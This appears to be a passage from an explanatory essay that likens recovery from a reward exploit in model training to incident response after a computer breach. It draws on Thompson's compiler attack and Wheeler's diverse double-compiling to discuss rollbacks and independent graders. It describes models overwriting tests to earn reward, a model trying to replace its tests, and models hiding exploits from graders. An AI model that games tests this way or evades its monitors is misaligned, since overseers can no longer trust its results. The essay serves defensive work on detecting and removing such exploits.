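| Step | Breached computer | Model with a reward exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Isolate the machine | Pause training, restrict the model's tools and stop reusing its outputs |
| Find the cause | Trace the intruder's way in and way of staying | Find the environments that reward the exploit |
| Remove | Delete malware and fix the flaw | Discard affected episodes and repair the grader |
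| Rebuild | Restore a backup from before the break-in | Resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit earned reward |
| Watch | Look for known traces of the intruder | Monitor training and test the model with old and new loopholes |

The rule about fixing the cause first applies even more strongly to training, because a faulty environment is still in the training mix, whereas an attacker has to come back and find the restored machine. Anthropic followed this rule with Mythos Preview.

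Dating the first compromise is also useful for AI models. Barracuda's customers had to look for traces going back to October 2022, although nobody had noticed anything until the following May. A developer should date an exploit from the first episode in which it earned reward, which may be long before staff saw it. Re-scoring doesn't change the weights, but it can help the developer choose a checkpoint. The developer runs the corrected grader over the archive, finds the earliest episode whose score drops, and picks a checkpoint from before that. This works for overwritten tests, but less well for habits that develop gradually, such as adding needless caveats.

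Responders distrust every backup made after the break-in, and Depthcharge shows why this has to include saved settings as well as programs. A developer who restores old weights may also keep newer files that the affected model helped to produce, including training data it wrote or selected. A list of tasks at the right difficulty is easy to overlook. If the affected model passed a task in 3% of its attempts by overwriting the tests, the task looks hard but possible, so it will be on the list and the restored model will train on it. The developer should measure the difficulty again with the restored checkpoint and the repaired grader.

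### Where the comparison weakens

Responders can find altered files by comparing their hashes with those in a trusted copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If 12 of a machine's 200,000 files have hashes that don't match, the responder can concentrate on those 12.

Comparing two checkpoints of a model does not show which changes matter, because training changes huge numbers of weights slightly whether or not the reward is faulty. A single change may also contribute both to overwriting tests and to writing good code. Hashing a checkpoint can show that nobody has altered it since it was saved, but not that the model was free of the exploit at the time. GRAFT's removable adapter is the closest equivalent to a malicious file that a developer can delete.

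A model also has no equivalent of a new gateway, which contains none of the attackers' code. Wong and colleagues' small coding model occasionally tried to replace its tests even before they had trained it. For a model, "known-good" can only mean that training had not yet rewarded the exploit. The model may already have the ability to cheat and a slight tendency to do so.

The comparison can also make the developer's problem look harder than it is. Barracuda's attackers watched the company's repairs and responded to them, but a learned exploit usually comes with no plan to preserve it. A habit of overwriting tests wouldn't lead a model to plant a copy of that habit in an older checkpoint, so the developer doesn't need to keep the investigation secret or hurry to finish before an opponent reacts. Ordinary tests are also more informative, because nobody has arranged for the habit to disappear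 during them.

That reassurance is limited because penalising exploits can lead a model to conceal them without intending to. A model that seeks reward and can recognise tests is even more like an intruder. The more evidence a developer has that a model reasons this way, the more closely the developer should follow the responders' rule of replacing what they cannot verify.

### Thompson's compiler

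A rebuild can also fail because the tool that performs it is compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. His example involves compilers, which translate human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers often use an existing version to build the next one.

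Thompson's attack has two parts. When the altered compiler compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. It also adds both parts of the attack to any compiler it compiles. The attacker can then delete every trace of the attack from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler.

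A developer could face a similar loop after a rollback. Suppose the developer restores a clean checkpoint and repairs the environments, but uses the affected model to judge the new episodes. If that model treats overwritten tests as success, it may give high scores to episodes that contain them, and the restored model will learn the exploit again. The developer could inspect the checkpoint and the repaired code without finding the cause. The same could happen if the affected model reviewed the environments or filtered the data.

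The nearest real case is the suspected feedback loop behind OpenAI's goblins, but that loop ran through training examples. Nobody has shown a loop in which a grader restores a deleted exploit. Such a loop would also work differently from Thompson's compiler, which contained deliberate instructions to recognise particular programs. A grader would only have to be too lenient about the same things.

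Responders first restore the systems that others depend on, such as the directory in NIST's example. A developer should likewise repair or replace its graders and monitors before it resumes training.

### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was supposedly built from its own source code by an identical copy of itself, the check has two stages:

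1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave like the suspect, but its bytes will differ because another compiler produced it.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again, then compare the output with the suspect, byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two files should be identical, because the suspect and the program from the first stage are both translations of the same source code and should turn the same input into the same output. If the suspect contains Thompson's attack, the second file will lack it, so the two files will differ.

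The second compiler may have bugs and even backdoors of its own, provided they do not affect this check in the same way as the suspect's. But compilation must always produce the same bytes from the same input. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If someone has written a backdoor into the source, the files will still match, and a person has to find it by reading the source code.

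### An independently trained model as a check

An independently trained model can't provide this kind of proof, because training with two different graders won't produce identical weights, and even two runs with the same grader usually differ. If a developer made training exactly repeatable, it could rerun it and confirm that the weights came from the stated data and rewards. This would be the true counterpart of Wheeler's check, with the same limitation. The exploit comes from the stated rewards, so a rerun that matched the original weights would reproduce the exploit too.

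The developer can compare the behaviour of two copies of the clean checkpoint, one trained further with the usual grader and the other with a model from another company as the grader. Both graders would then score the episodes from both copies, and people would read the episodes where the two graders' scores differ. If the first copy overwrote tests much more often than the second, the usual grader would be the most likely cause. The developer would need several runs of each kind to rule out chance, and nobody appears to have tried this after a rollback.

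The value of the second grader depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Suppose each grader misses 40% of exploits. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose a quarter of exploits fool both graders every time, and each misses a fifth of the rest independently. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28

The second grader has cut the share of exploits missed from 40% to 28%, and running the same two graders again would not find the rest.

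Models are more likely to share mistakes than Wheeler's compilers are. Two unrelated groups of programmers are very unlikely to insert the same secret password by accident, but models from different companies can learn the same exploit independently because weak tests reward it wherever they are used. The models may also have been trained on the same public text or on each other's outputs.

Hidden preferences transfer less strongly between unrelated models, which suggests that using graders with different origins may still help. That result does not measure how often two graders miss the same exploit. A developer could test this by planting known exploits in a set of episodes and counting those that both graders miss.

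For some exploits, the best second grader is an ordinary program. A short one that runs the original tests on the submitted code will expose an overwritten test, and it isn't trained on any model's episodes. An independent model is more useful where the verdict requires judgement, as with Mythos Preview's notes to an absent reviewer. The developer could also use one of its own models from before the exploit appeared. That model can't have inherited the exploit from the affected one, but it will usually be less capable, so it may miss a subtle exploit.
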